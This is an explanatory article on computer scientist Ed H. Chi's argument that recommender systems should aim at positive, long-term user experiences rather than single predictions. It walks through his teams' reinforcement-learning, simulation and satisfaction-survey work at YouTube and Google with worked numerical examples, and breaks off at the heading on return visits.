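# Ed H. Chi on user value and long-term satisfaction in recommender systems

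## What does Ed Chi say a recommender should aim for?

Ed H. Chi is a computer scientist at Google whose teams built parts of the systems that recommend videos on YouTube and apps in the Google Play store. According to his curriculum vitae, Chi earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 1999 under John Riedl, a pioneer of recommender research, and then spent twelve years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). There he led the Information Scent project, which studied how people surf the web, and later a research area on how social websites help groups remember, think and reason. He joined Google in February 2011, worked at first on friend and content suggestions for the social network Google+, and from 2015 to 2017 led a team that launched several changes to YouTube's recommender. He then led research teams in Google Brain, the machine learning group that became part of Google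 DeepMind in 2023. His work has since expanded to include large language models, and Chi (2025) gives his title as vice president of research in the biography on his website.

A recommender is a system that chooses which items, such as videos, to show a user. A large one must choose from millions of items or more in a fraction of a second, so engineers split the job into stages. Candidate generation, or retrieval, uses a fast, rough method to cut the catalog to perhaps a few hundred videos, for instance by picking what people with a similar history have watched. Ranking then uses a slower, more careful model to predict how the user would respond to each one, and sorts them by score. A last step often rearranges the list to reduce repetition. The system logs whether the user clicks, watches, skips or leaves, and engineers train the next version on those logs. The logs contain no responses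 to videos the recommender never showed. AI Engineer's *Recommendation Systems*, an introduction for practitioners, describes such systems as learning from "the responses their choices make possible".

Suppose a YouTube user with a dripping tap clicks a 20-minute repair video on the home page and watches 18 minutes of it. The click and the 18 minutes are engagement, meaning what users do with items, which the system records as a signal of interest. If YouTube later asks for a rating and the user gives two stars out of five because the repair took one minute and the rest was padding, that rating measures satisfaction, or how good the user judged the experience to be. User value is the benefit the person got from using the system. Here it depends on whether the tap still drips and whether the video was worth 18 minutes, and no log records either. Regret is one indirect sign. *Long Term User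 Value* (2025), a policy report on recommender design from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, treats widespread regret among users as evidence that a platform is failing their long-term preferences.

Engineers cannot train a model directly on whether a viewer's sink stopped leaking. They train it on a proxy objective, a measurable quantity, such as minutes watched, that stands in for what they want. *Beyond Engagement*, an article from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies and civil society groups together, places the difficulty in this step, where designers have to express concepts and values in "low-level data such as clicks and comments". If the catalog also had a four-minute video that fixed the tap and earned five stars, a recommender that ranks by minutes watched would still put the padded video first.

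### From good predictions to good experiences

Chi put his view of the goal most directly in the abstract for *Building and Understanding Recommenders for Long-Term User Experiences*, an online seminar at the University of Michigan on April 22, 2021. Chi (2021) wrote that the understanding of what recommenders are for has evolved from "making individual good predictions of user interest" to "creating positive, long-term experiences". The abstract is about 200 words long and contains claims without arguments for them, so some of what follows is interpretation.

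A prediction can be judged within minutes. If the model predicted that the user would watch the tap video, and the user did, it succeeded. Judging an experience over months also means looking at what came after, such as whether the home page filled up with plumbing videos and whether the user kept trusting the system. Chi says that optimizing over "long-term user trajectories", the whole sequence of what a person sees and does, is much harder than optimizing one guess. He also says that the new aim makes clear "the recommender responsibility in shaping the user experience".

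Responsibility here is probably moral as well as causal, because Chi opens the abstract by asking how recommenders "can and should" shape experiences, and "should" is a moral word. This is reasonable. Someone who builds a system that picks a person's videos every evening for a year can't easily say, as the builder of a pure predictor could, that it only predicted tastes the person already had, because the recommendations helped shape those tastes.

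Chi's position depends mostly on the words "positive" and "long-term", and he defines neither in the abstract. "Positive" could mean that users enjoyed themselves, that they would think, on reflection, that the time was well spent, or that their lives went better. "Long-term" could mean a month or ten years. A team that wanted to build what Chi describes would have to choose a meaning for each word before writing any code.

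Chi's historical claim is also only that the *understanding* of the objective has evolved, not that practice has. Two years later, three of his colleagues at Google Research, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), wrote in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most recommender research, and "most practical recommenders of any import", still relied on local, myopic optimization of what individual users see. They thought this significantly reduced users' long-term utility. If they were right, the understanding Chi described was well ahead of most of the field's systems.

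Most of the abstract describes methods: reinforcement learning from logged data, simulations of how a recommender affects its users, and ways of pursuing several objectives under safety constraints. Chi introduces them all with "we" but switches to "I'll comment" for the closing argument, which is some reason to take it as his own opinion rather than a finding of his teams.

### Wicked problems and single numbers

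That argument is that recommenders are "dynamic wicked problems that are socially complex with no stopping points". The term "wicked problem" goes back to Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, Berkeley professors of design and planning, who used it in 1973 for matters like poverty or the route of a new freeway. People disagree about what the problem is, every attempt to solve it changes it, and planners stop when they run out of money or patience. A chess problem, by contrast, has a fixed statement and a clear end. Recommenders fit the description of a wicked problem fairly well. If the ranking favors long videos, creators make longer ones, viewers get used to them or tire of them, and the next model has to work with a catalog and an audience that the previous model helped change.

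Chi then claims that the objectives of a model are "hard or impossible to summarize" in loss functions that serve as "boundary objects". A loss function is a formula that turns the gap between a model's predictions and what happened into one number, which training makes as small as possible. If the model predicted that the user would watch 11 minutes of the tap video and the user watched 18, the squared error, a common loss, would be (18 − 11)² = 49. A prediction of 17 minutes would reduce the loss to 1, but both numbers measure only the error in predicted watch time, not anything about the tap.

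A boundary object, a term from the sociology of science, is something definite enough for different groups to share but loose enough for each to interpret in its own way. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of a natural history museum, where trappers, amateur collectors, administrators and biologists used the same specimens and maps for their own ends. Inside a technology company, the loss function can be a boundary object. The engineer sees something to minimize, the product manager sees this year's goal, and the policy team sees, or hopes to see, the company's promises to users. On the most natural reading, Chi's point is that the formula cannot capture everything these people mean by it.

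The two tap videos show how the trouble arises even when the engineers mean well. Suppose they decide that minutes alone are too crude and score each video by minutes watched plus a weight *w* times its star rating. The padded video scores 18 + 2*w* and the short one 4 + 5*w*. The short one wins only if 3*w* is greater than 14, that is, if one star is worth more than four minutes and forty seconds of watching. The logs contain the minutes and the stars, but not how many minutes a star is worth. Somebody has to choose that number, and the choice is a judgment about what is good for people, even though it appears in the formula as a constant. By late 2021 instructors were teaching this problem. Grosse and Coyne (2021), in *Embedded Ethics*, divided a lecture on recommender objectives in the University of Toronto's introductory machine learning course into a technical half and an ethical half.

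Chi's claim implies that a good score on a single metric never settles whether a recommender is doing well, and that teams should treat the metric as provisional and expect to replace it. He does not conclude that engineers should give up loss functions, and every method in the rest of the abstract needs something to optimize. He asks for "learning objects that help us archive and make sense of the evolving problem". In education, a "learning object" is a reusable piece of digital course material, which does not obviously fit here. Chi's wording suggests something more like a record of which objectives a team tried, what went wrong with them and how its idea of the problem changed. He gives no example in the abstract, and this is the least developed part of his position.

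Engineers who leave a judgment about objectives out of the loss function still have to make it when they choose a metric for live experiments, which are randomized comparisons of two versions on real users. An engineer could reasonably argue that a loss function doesn't have to summarize anybody's objectives. It only has to push the system in roughly the right direction, because live experiments will catch the cases where it pushes wrongly, and the industry more or less works this way. But the experiment's metric can be wrong too. In the program of SIGIR's *SIRIP* (2021), the industry track of a leading conference on search, Widad Machmouchi of Microsoft warned that teams very easily build experiment metrics with undetected weaknesses that end up pointing the wrong way.

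Chi does not settle whether the summary is "hard" or "impossible", and the difference matters. If it is hard, researchers can improve measurement with more surveys and longer horizons, and may one day find a good enough proxy. If it is impossible, better proxies still help, but a company would also need a permanent process for noticing when its objective is out of date and debating the next one, which is closer to governance than to research. Chi's remark about learning objects makes sense only if he takes this second possibility at least partly seriously.

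### Arrow's theorem and accuracy

In September 2019, two years before the Michigan seminar, Chi approached the same difficulty through conflicting interests, in a keynote at a Copenhagen workshop on recommenders that serve several parties at once. The talk was titled "From Arrow's Impossibility Theorem to Multi-Stakeholder, Multi-task, and More Inclusive Recommendations". The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when people rank three or more options, no method of merging their rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one person a dictator. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford course text, summarizes the result by saying that with three or more alternatives there is no "perfect" voting rule. Viewers, creators, advertisers and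 the platform would rank the same videos differently, so whoever merges their rankings has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions.

Chi's CV gives only the title of this talk. In *RMSE*, the organizers' account of the workshop, Burke, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019) confirm that he gave the keynote. As background, they explain that sellers and other users have their own interests, that a retailer may want to promote its more profitable products, and that goals such as fairness can conflict with what an individual user prefers. They do not report his argument, so how he reasoned from Arrow to "more inclusive" recommendations is unknown.

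The theorem applies to recommenders less directly than the title might suggest, because it concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one thing to another. Recommenders work with scores, and adding up weighted scores is a well-known way around Arrow, provided that one party's points are comparable with another's. As with the tap videos, someone must still decide how much advertising revenue offsets one annoyed viewer, since neither the theorem nor the data determines the answer.

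Chi gave several talks under the heading "Beyond Being Accurate" in 2020 and 2021, but there is little evidence that they made the argument he gave at Michigan, despite the similar-sounding title. The program page for Chi's *Beyond Being Accurate* (2020), an invited talk at a workshop on machine learning for media discovery, has no abstract. IRS2020 (2020), a workshop on industrial recommenders, lists a talk with nearly the same title and a speaker's biography. Only the July 2021 version, a keynote with his Google colleague Minmin Chen at SIGIR, has a full abstract, and it is about engineering. Chi and Chen ask why recommendation has improved more slowly than machine translation or computer vision, and they blame huge but noisy and sparse data, changing preferences and catalogs, and the need to answer fast. They add the newer challenge of making models "more inclusive and robust", then list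 techniques that had contributed to about 320 improvements in Google products over three years. Going beyond accuracy here seems to mean handling real-world conditions, with some attention to diversity and inclusiveness. The abstract does not discuss what a recommender is for, a question Chi had put to the Michigan seminar less than three months earlier.

### Engagement, experience, satisfaction

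Chi describes the goal in different words in different places. In his CV, he credits his team with "introducing long-term engagement optimization to the Google Play recommendation system", and his list of systems includes a Google Play "Engagement Recommender" and "User Engagement Improvements" to YouTube's home page, both from 2016. The Michigan abstract does not contain the word "engagement". It uses "experience" repeatedly and "satisfaction" once, as something that reinforcement learning "can significantly improve". Chi and Chen use none of the three words in the SIGIR abstract.

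Chi used "experience" for conference audiences and "engagement" for the products in the same year, so he did not start out with engagement and later switch to experience. The CV also lists a talk from August 2016 called "Optimizing User Experience in the Age of Machine Learning and Data Science", and a similar title from 2017.

Engagement, satisfaction and user value are different things, even over the long term. Someone who opens an app every night for a year because it is useful leaves much the same engagement log as someone who does so while wishing they could stop. The two might report different satisfaction if asked, and the value they get from the app surely differs. A skeptic will therefore suspect that "positive, long-term experiences" is a flattering term for retention. A more charitable reader will point out that a CV follows the names product teams give their projects, and that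 Chi chose his words more freely at Michigan. We can't tell from his wording alone which reading is right. The objectives his teams actually gave their systems to maximize are much better evidence.

His more recent statements don't help much either. Chi (2023) opened *The LLM Revolution*, a talk at a conference in Taiwan, with the surprising performance of large language models. He has continued to work on recommendation: dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as a co-author of a 2024 paper on using language models' reasoning to improve personalized recommenders. His current biography still names recommendation as a research focus, alongside his team's work on Astra, a "universal assistant" that would itself have to choose what to show people. He does not discuss in the biography what such an assistant should aim for. He sums up his product work since 2013 as more than 1,000 improvements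 and tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

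## How did Chi's teams use reinforcement learning to look beyond the next click?

Chi names no papers in his abstract for the University of Michigan School of Information's *DS/CSS Seminar* (2021), but three that he co-authored closely fit the methods he lists. One is on learning from logs, one on simulation and one on safety constraints. Alex Beutel, a colleague who worked on all three, lists talks with the same title as Chi's in *Alex Beutel's Research*, at Spotify that month and at Twitter the next, so the material was probably the team's rather than Chi's alone.

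### A YouTube session as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring the most reward, a number engineers define, over time. It had done well at games, where a program can play millions of rounds against itself. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to one of YouTube's candidate generators. Chi is the last of the paper's six authors.

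In their setup, the state is a list of numbers that summarizes what the user has watched so far. An action is recommending one video out of millions. The reward is a number the system records after the user responds, and it is zero if the user doesn't click. The policy, written π(a|s), is the probability of recommending video *a* to a user in state *s*. After each response, the system updates the state with a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence one event at a time, and uses the policy to choose the next video.

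A click predictor asks how likely the user is to click this video now. A reinforcement learning recommender credits each recommendation with what followed it as well:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chen and colleagues use it mainly to make their estimates less noisy.

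If the reward is minutes watched and γ is 0.9, a user who watches 18 minutes of the padded tap-repair video and leaves gives the system a total of 18. Another user watches the four-minute video, is pleased with it, and stays for two more videos of 12 and 10 minutes, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 10 = 22.9. The short video has the higher total, although a system that looked only at the next video would have chosen the padded one. But a third user, who watches the short video, fixes the tap and closes the app, gives the system only 4. A longer horizon helps only if the benefit to the user later increases whatever the reward measures.

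### Learning from another system's logs

The training method, REINFORCE, is an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly:

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(a|s)]

J is the policy's expected total reward, E is the average over many recommendations, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make video *a* more likely in state *s*. After each recommendation, the algorithm takes a step in that direction, and the step is larger if more reward followed.

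The formula holds only if the policy being trained chose the videos in the logs. But at YouTube, the logs came from earlier versions of the model and from other recommenders that chose videos quite differently, and engineers collected them over hours before releasing an update. Training would therefore raise a video's probability many times just because the old system had shown it constantly.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items. Item *i* earns a reward of *i*, so item 10 is the best, but the old policy showed item *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55, which is 10/55 for item 1 and only 1/55 for item 10. Uncorrected training settles on probabilities proportional to reward times past exposure, or *i*(11 − *i*). Items 5 and 6 therefore get the highest probability, 30/220 each, or about 14%. Item 10 gets 10/220, less than 5% and the same as item 1. The average reward rises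 from 4 under the old policy to 5.5, but always showing item 10 would earn 10.

Off-policy correction multiplies each step by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the logging policy's:

weight = π(a|s) / β(a|s)

If the new policy initially gives each of the ten items a probability of 1/10, a logged appearance of item 10 has a weight of (1/10)/(1/55) = 5.5, and one of item 1 has a weight of 0.55. Each appearance of item 10 counts ten times as much as one of item 1, which offsets item 10 appearing a tenth as often, and training converges on always choosing item 10.

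An exact correction would also multiply by the same kind of ratio for every later recommendation in the session, and by a factor for how much more often the new policy would bring users into that state. The product can grow very large. If the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the weight would be 2²⁰, over a million, and a single session could dominate the training data. Chen and colleagues drop the later ratios and the state factor, and accept a small bias that stays limited as long as the new policy stays close to the old one.

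This is sensible engineering, but it has a drawback for Chi's larger aim. The total R still includes what users did later, but under the old recommender. The state factor describes how a new policy would change the mix of states users end up in, which is close to what Chi means by shaping the user experience. So the method looks past the next click without fully accounting for how its own later recommendations would change the user.

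YouTube could not log β directly, because several recommenders were running at once and some always made the same choice in the same state. The team therefore trained a second output of the neural network to estimate β from the logged choices. Because a very small β produces a very large weight, they also capped the weights at e³, or about 20.

### Filling a page

The correction so far finds the single best video, but YouTube shows a whole page. Choosing the best set of 16 videos out of millions is hopeless, as the number of possible sets is astronomical, so Chen and colleagues simplify. They assume that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's expected return doesn't depend on its neighbors. Then they imagine drawing K videos independently from the policy and removing duplicates. A video with probability π makes it onto the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ.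 The derivative of this expression with respect to π gives the multiplier that they add to the importance weight:

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

For K = 16, a good video with π = 0.001 has a multiplier of about 15.8. It would appear on fewer than 2% of pages, so training strongly increases its probability. At π = 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.0005. The video is already almost certain to be on the page, so increasing its probability further gains nothing, and the remaining probability can go to other videos.

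A second simulation had two places to fill from ten items: one worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1. The standard correction put nearly all its probability on the item worth 10 and no longer distinguished the item worth 9 from those worth 1. The top-K version still gave the item worth 9 a substantial share.

The model's main weakness is its assumption about neighbors. Ten nearly identical tap-repair videos are worth much less to a viewer than ten times the value of one, and the model cannot learn this from the page. Later stages of the system can reduce the repetition, but they are not part of the reinforcement learning.

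### The live experiments

The team ran live experiments on YouTube, over several days each, in which a fairly small share of users got the modified candidate generator. Both versions used the same reward function and kept training on new data, with a lag of less than a day. The main metric was ViewTime, the amount of time users spent watching videos. Apart from a test of exploration, Chen and colleagues report these results:

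| Change | Compared with | ViewTime | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add off-policy correction | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Add top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | Not given |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | Not given |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | Not given |
| Raise the cap on weights from e³ to e⁵ | Cap of e³ | −0.52% | Not given |

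The percentages don't add up to a total, because each successful change became part of the system that supplied the next experiment's data. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.85% is about half a minute, which is tiny for one person but valuable to a company with YouTube's audience. The tests with different values of K also support the theory well. When K was set to 1, which turns the top-K method back into the standard correction, most of the gain disappeared.

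The off-policy correction changed the recommendations as intended. The share of nominations from outside the old model's favorites nearly tripled, which weakened a "rich get richer" cycle in which videos get nominated because earlier models nominated them. It is less clear whether users were better off. The number of videos viewed rose 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". But total watching time did not measurably change, so people may just as well have been giving up on more videos partway through. In the next experiment, the number of videos fell slightly while ViewTime rose, and the team counted that as an improvement too. Nobody can tell from these two metrics whether enjoyment rose without deciding in advance which one measures it.

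Chen and colleagues say they aim to maximize "each user's long term satisfaction". They designed the immediate reward to "reflect different user activities", and they name clicks and watch time as indicators of satisfaction. They don't publish the exact formula, but they mention no surveys, so the reward measured engagement rather than satisfaction.

The system's "long term" was 4 to 10 hours, the period over which it summed rewards. That is long compared with a click, and it covers an evening of watching or a return visit later in the day, but not the following week. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis of research from several disciplines, reports that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. Even three months is more than 200 times as long as a ten-hour window. If a policy satisfied people for an evening but made them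 tire of YouTube over several months, neither this reward nor an experiment of a few days would be likely to detect it.

### Users with no tastes

Better rewards alone would not show engineers how their recommender affects people. If someone's home page fills up with hit songs, either the recommender pushed hits or the person likes them, and the logs mix the two together. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), again including Chi, illustrate the problem by asking whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or only reflects what users already want.

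They answer it by simulating users who have no preferences about the items. The recommender offers a list, a simulated user picks an item, the recommender updates its model of that user, and the cycle repeats. One kind of user picks at random, another favors items higher on the list, and the "lazy" kind always takes the top item. Because these choices don't depend on what the items are, any trend in what the users consume must come from the recommender and the starting history. The researchers can then add a preference of a chosen strength and see how the system responds.

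They tracked the popularity of the recommended movies. They trained their first recommender on MovieLens, a public set of about a million movie ratings from 6,040 people, then simulated 150 further choices for each person, starting from that person's real history. The first recommendations were much more popular than the movies in the person's history, as expected from earlier research on popularity bias. After that, popularity declined for almost everyone. Researchers would have missed this decline if they had looked only at the first step.

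The second was a large production recommender with millions of items. Yao and colleagues don't name the product, though they once call its items videos. Each simulated user began with one random video, on average near the 50th percentile of popularity. For users who chose at random, the first recommendation raised the average by about 33 points, and after 50 steps it was near the 83rd percentile. The first video's popularity had little effect on where users ended up. Users whose first video came from the least popular quarter went from about the 14th percentile to the 82nd, and users who began in the most popular quarter went from the 88th to the 84th.

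Results also varied a lot around the averages. The typical trend after the first step was slightly downward, but 41% of the random choosers had an upward one. When the researchers gave users a preference for popular or obscure videos, the recommender responded on the first step. The trend then ran mildly against the user's preference, so different users ended up closer together than they had been after the first step. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model was either reacting strongly to noise or ignoring the starting video and defaulting to fairly popular videos.

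The second explanation seems quite reasonable to me for a system that knows almost nothing about a new user, and it isn't obviously a fault.

Videos are popular partly because many people like them. Popularity is also very different from the unhealthy eating in the opening example, and the study did not measure whether users had a good experience.

The simulation also leaves out the feedback loop created by retraining. The researchers kept the model's parameters fixed during each run, reasoning that companies rarely retrain after every click. Over months, though, a real system does retrain on choices it helped bring about, which is much of what makes recommendation a wicked problem in Chi's sense. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, writing that once researchers can see whole trajectories, it becomes "even less clear what types of trajectories a recommender should create".

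### Protecting the worst-off users

The simulation study also gives a reason to look beyond averages. Even if only a few people would skip meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether the system would encourage them to do so. *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*, a 2020 workshop paper by Ashudeep Singh, Yoni Halpern, Nithum Thain, Konstantina Christakopoulou, Chi, Jilin Chen and Alex Beutel, turns that concern into a training objective. Singh was a Cornell student interning at Google, according to Beutel.

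Safe reinforcement learning usually maximizes an expected reward J(π) while keeping an expected cost C(π) below a limit *b* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For a recommender, the reward could be engagement and the cost could be a user's total exposure to unhealthy items, which Singh and his co-authors call "health risk".

An expected cost is an average, and an average can look fine while a few people fare terribly. Suppose that policy A shows 95 out of 100 users no harmful videos and the other five 40 each, while policy B shows everybody three. The average is 2 under A and 3 under B, so a limit on the average favors A. Singh and his co-authors use a different measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst-off share of cases:

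CVaR = E[H | H ≥ q]

*H* is a user's total harm, and *q* is the threshold that marks off the worst share, say 5%. In the example, the CVaR at 5% is 40 under A and 3 under B, so the ranking reverses. Gu and colleagues describe the method as using a policy gradient, like the YouTube work, and applying CVaR to the health risk that builds up over a sequence of recommendations.

Protection of this kind normally lowers average performance. An earlier paper, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), tested algorithms with a CVaR constraint on personalized advertising. They earned a lower expected reward than ordinary algorithms but did better in the worst cases. Those cases involved the advertiser's revenue rather than a person's health, but the calculation is the same. CVaR makes explicit how much engagement to give up and what share of users counts as the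 worst-off, but it doesn't help decide what makes a video unhealthy.

A harm penalty can also fail to change what a platform recommends. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) study a platform that never recommends harmful items itself, though users who reject its suggestions may find some elsewhere. The platform maximizes the probability of a click minus the probability of harm weighted by λ. If users' tastes are fixed, the probability of harm is (1 − p) × h, where *p* is the probability of a click and *h* is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. The objective is then p − λ(1 − p)h, which rises with *p* whatever λ is, so the best policy is to maximize clicks, as it would be without the penalty.

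This changes once the model includes the drift of users' tastes toward what they consume, because a recommendation that gets a click today may make harmful items more attractive tomorrow. In simulations with MovieLens data, where parental guidance ratings determined which movies counted as harmful, policies that accounted for this drift did up to 77% better than the alternatives on the combined objective. The result supports Chi's emphasis on trajectories. It also makes the approximation in the YouTube paper look more serious, because the state factor that Chen and colleagues dropped would account for changes in users' tastes.

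### What has changed since 2025

A system cannot use importance weights to learn about a video that no earlier policy ever showed, because the video's β is zero and the logs contain no response to reweight. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) addresses this case with a method called Safe OPG. The method uses a model's predicted rewards for new items, but accepts a new policy only if a cautious lower estimate of the policy's value stays above a threshold. In their MovieLens simulation, the researchers set that threshold at 95% of the average reward in the existing logs. "Safe" here means that the system's average performance is protected from a bad update, which differs from what Singh and his co-authors meant by the word. A policy could pass this test and still treat a small group of users badly.

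Simulated users have changed more. In 2019, Chen and colleagues thought realistic simulation of recommendation data was not viable. Yao and colleagues considered realistic users at least as hard to build as good recommenders, which is partly why their simulated users were so simple. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) builds simulated users from language models. Each has a persona inferred from historical data, a memory and a way of perceiving what is on the screen. Bougie and Watanabe report that these users match real people's behavior more closely than earlier simulations. They also used simulated A/B tests to tune a recommender and then saw engagement improve among real users.

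That makes it easier to test a policy over a long sequence of choices before any real person sees it. But giving a simulated user a personality brings back a problem that Yao and colleagues had removed. If the simulated user drifts toward junk, the cause may be the recommender or the persona, and engineers would still need something like the users with no tastes to tell which.

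## What did they measure in place of long-term satisfaction?

Reinforcement learning maximizes whatever reward engineers define, and satisfaction is hard to include in that reward because users rarely report it. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that users answer only about 2% of the surveys Google shows them. Long-term outcomes also arrive late. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed occasional users of a large platform who became frequent ones, and found that the change took a median of 14 weeks. By then a user might have seen hundreds of recommendations, and nobody could tell which ones had caused the change. Chi and his co-authors therefore tried a series of substitute measures.

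### Likes and ratings

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the earliest example, the system that picks what YouTube suggests after the current video. Chi is the last of the paper's ten authors. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, a neural network makes several separate predictions. Some are about engagement, such as whether the user will click and how long they will watch. Others are about satisfaction, such as whether they will like or dismiss the video and how they will rate it.

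Training one network to predict such different behaviors can make it worse at all of them. The team therefore gave it several small subnetworks, called "experts", and the system learns how much to rely on each expert for each prediction. A side network estimates how much a video's position on the page affects users' responses to it. Without that correction, clicks on the top video would partly reflect the old ranking's decision to place it there.

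The system multiplies the predictions together, with a weight on each, to get one score. A simple version of such a formula is

score = (expected minutes)ᵃ × (probability of a like)ᵇ

Suppose the padded tap video has 18 expected minutes and a 2% chance of a like, and the short one has 4 minutes and a 10% chance. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the short video scores higher, 0.40 to 0.36. If *b* is 0.5, the padded one scores higher, about 2.5 to 1.3. The scores are equal at *b* ≈ 0.93. As with minutes and stars, the data don't determine the weights. YouTube engineers tuned them by hand, aiming for the "best performance on both user engagements and user satisfactions".

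So success meant doing well on two kinds of measure at once, an advance on the watch time that Chen and colleagues reported the same year. Christakopoulou and colleagues point out that most people never press like or dismiss, which weakens the satisfaction measures because their signal comes mainly from the minority who do.

### Predicted survey answers

Christakopoulou and colleagues, with Chi as the second-to-last author, used surveys instead. Google showed these to users uniformly and asked them to rate, from one to five, a randomly chosen item from their recent history. In more than two million rated interactions, people who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But satisfaction still varied a lot among people who had watched the same fraction of an item, so watch time can't replace the survey question.

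Only about one in several thousand engagement signals comes with an answer, so the team predicted the missing answers. They added a second output to the REINFORCE recommender (the policy gradient system of the previous section) to estimate the probability that a user would give an item four or five stars. This output uses what the main network has learned about users and items, but the researchers blocked its errors from altering what the two share. They also trained the policy on engagement alone until the predictions were good enough to use.

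The new reward is engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. Suppose a user watches a 10-minute video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.3 and a 6-minute one with 0.9. The first video scores higher on minutes alone, but the second scores higher on the new reward, with 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 compared to 10 × 0.3 = 3.

In live experiments, this plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A blunter rule worked better. It sets the reward to zero if predicted satisfaction is below 0.75 and otherwise multiplies as before, so the 10-minute video gets no reward. Under this rule, 10 minutes at 0.74 gets 0 and 10 minutes at 0.76 gets 7.6, though the predictions are surely not precise enough to reliably tell the two apart. Still, the rule clearly steered the policy toward items people were likely to rate highly.

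The experiments ran for over a month, much longer than the few days of the 2019 tests, and compared the new reward with an engagement-only one:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows are the team's main result, and they also rely on predictions. There were too few real answers, so a separate model estimated how each user would have rated each item, and the team combined these estimates with measured engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues call the estimates "ground truth" scores, which overstates their reliability. The likes and dismissals are better evidence, because they moved in the right direction even though the team had not trained the satisfaction model on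 them.

None of this solves the problem of the 98% who don't answer. Suppose 1,000 people see a survey about a video that satisfied exactly half of them. If 3% of the satisfied half respond and 1% of the others do, Google gets 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones. The response rate is 2%, as in the paper, but the video appears to have satisfied 75% of viewers instead of 50%. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspected something like this, since most of the answers they received were favorable. They gave unfavorable answers three to five times the weight in training, which helped the model distinguish them from favorable ones. They then adjusted its predictions to match the proportions in the survey answers, which would bring the estimate in the example back to 75%.

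They also found that the model could predict answers as well from the user's history and context alone as from the item, its creator and the time spent on it. This may be because some people rate generously. If so, the model is partly learning who gives five stars, which doesn't help it choose between two videos for the same person.

The measure nevertheless became important at YouTube. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which Chi did not co-author, adopted a similar one as the main objective of a new system for combining predictions into a ranking. YouTube first used the system on the page where people watch videos, replacing a formula that engineers had tuned by automated search, and later extended it to the home page and Shorts, its short-video section. In its first live test, the system improved long-term cumulative satisfaction, as measured by the model, by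 0.21%. A better model of how people scan a list added 0.66%.

The system scores a video by its "lift", the expected future reward if the user clicks minus the expected reward if they leave the page without clicking. If a click is worth 10 and leaving is worth 7, because the user will probably find something through search, the lift is only 3. When Wu and colleagues tested setting the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so a team responsible only for the watch page would have launched the worse version. The system learns how to combine its predictions, but people still use live experiments to set the limits on its secondary objectives.

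Other companies have the same shortage of answers. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe a questionnaire that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, showed on about 0.5% of video views. Users answered fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the possible answers are satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. It appears at the bottom of the player once someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, whereas Google's users rate something they have already watched.

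Li and colleagues object to training a satisfaction model separately and feeding its predictions into the recommender, because such a system is slow to learn from new questionnaire answers. They give the questionnaire data its own small set of parameters inside the ranking model, so that clicks and watch time don't overwhelm it. They then train the ranking model directly on preferences, raising the score of a preferred video relative to a less preferred one. The company deployed the system after satisfaction metrics improved in live experiments.

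To check the questionnaire, they compared answers with behavior and found that dissatisfied users also engaged less than usual with the video. This is mildly reassuring but not a sufficient test, because the questionnaire is only needed if answers sometimes differ from behavior, which is why the Google team valued surveys. The timing of the questions also matters, because someone seven seconds into a repair video can't yet know whether it will help them fix the tap.

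### Return visits

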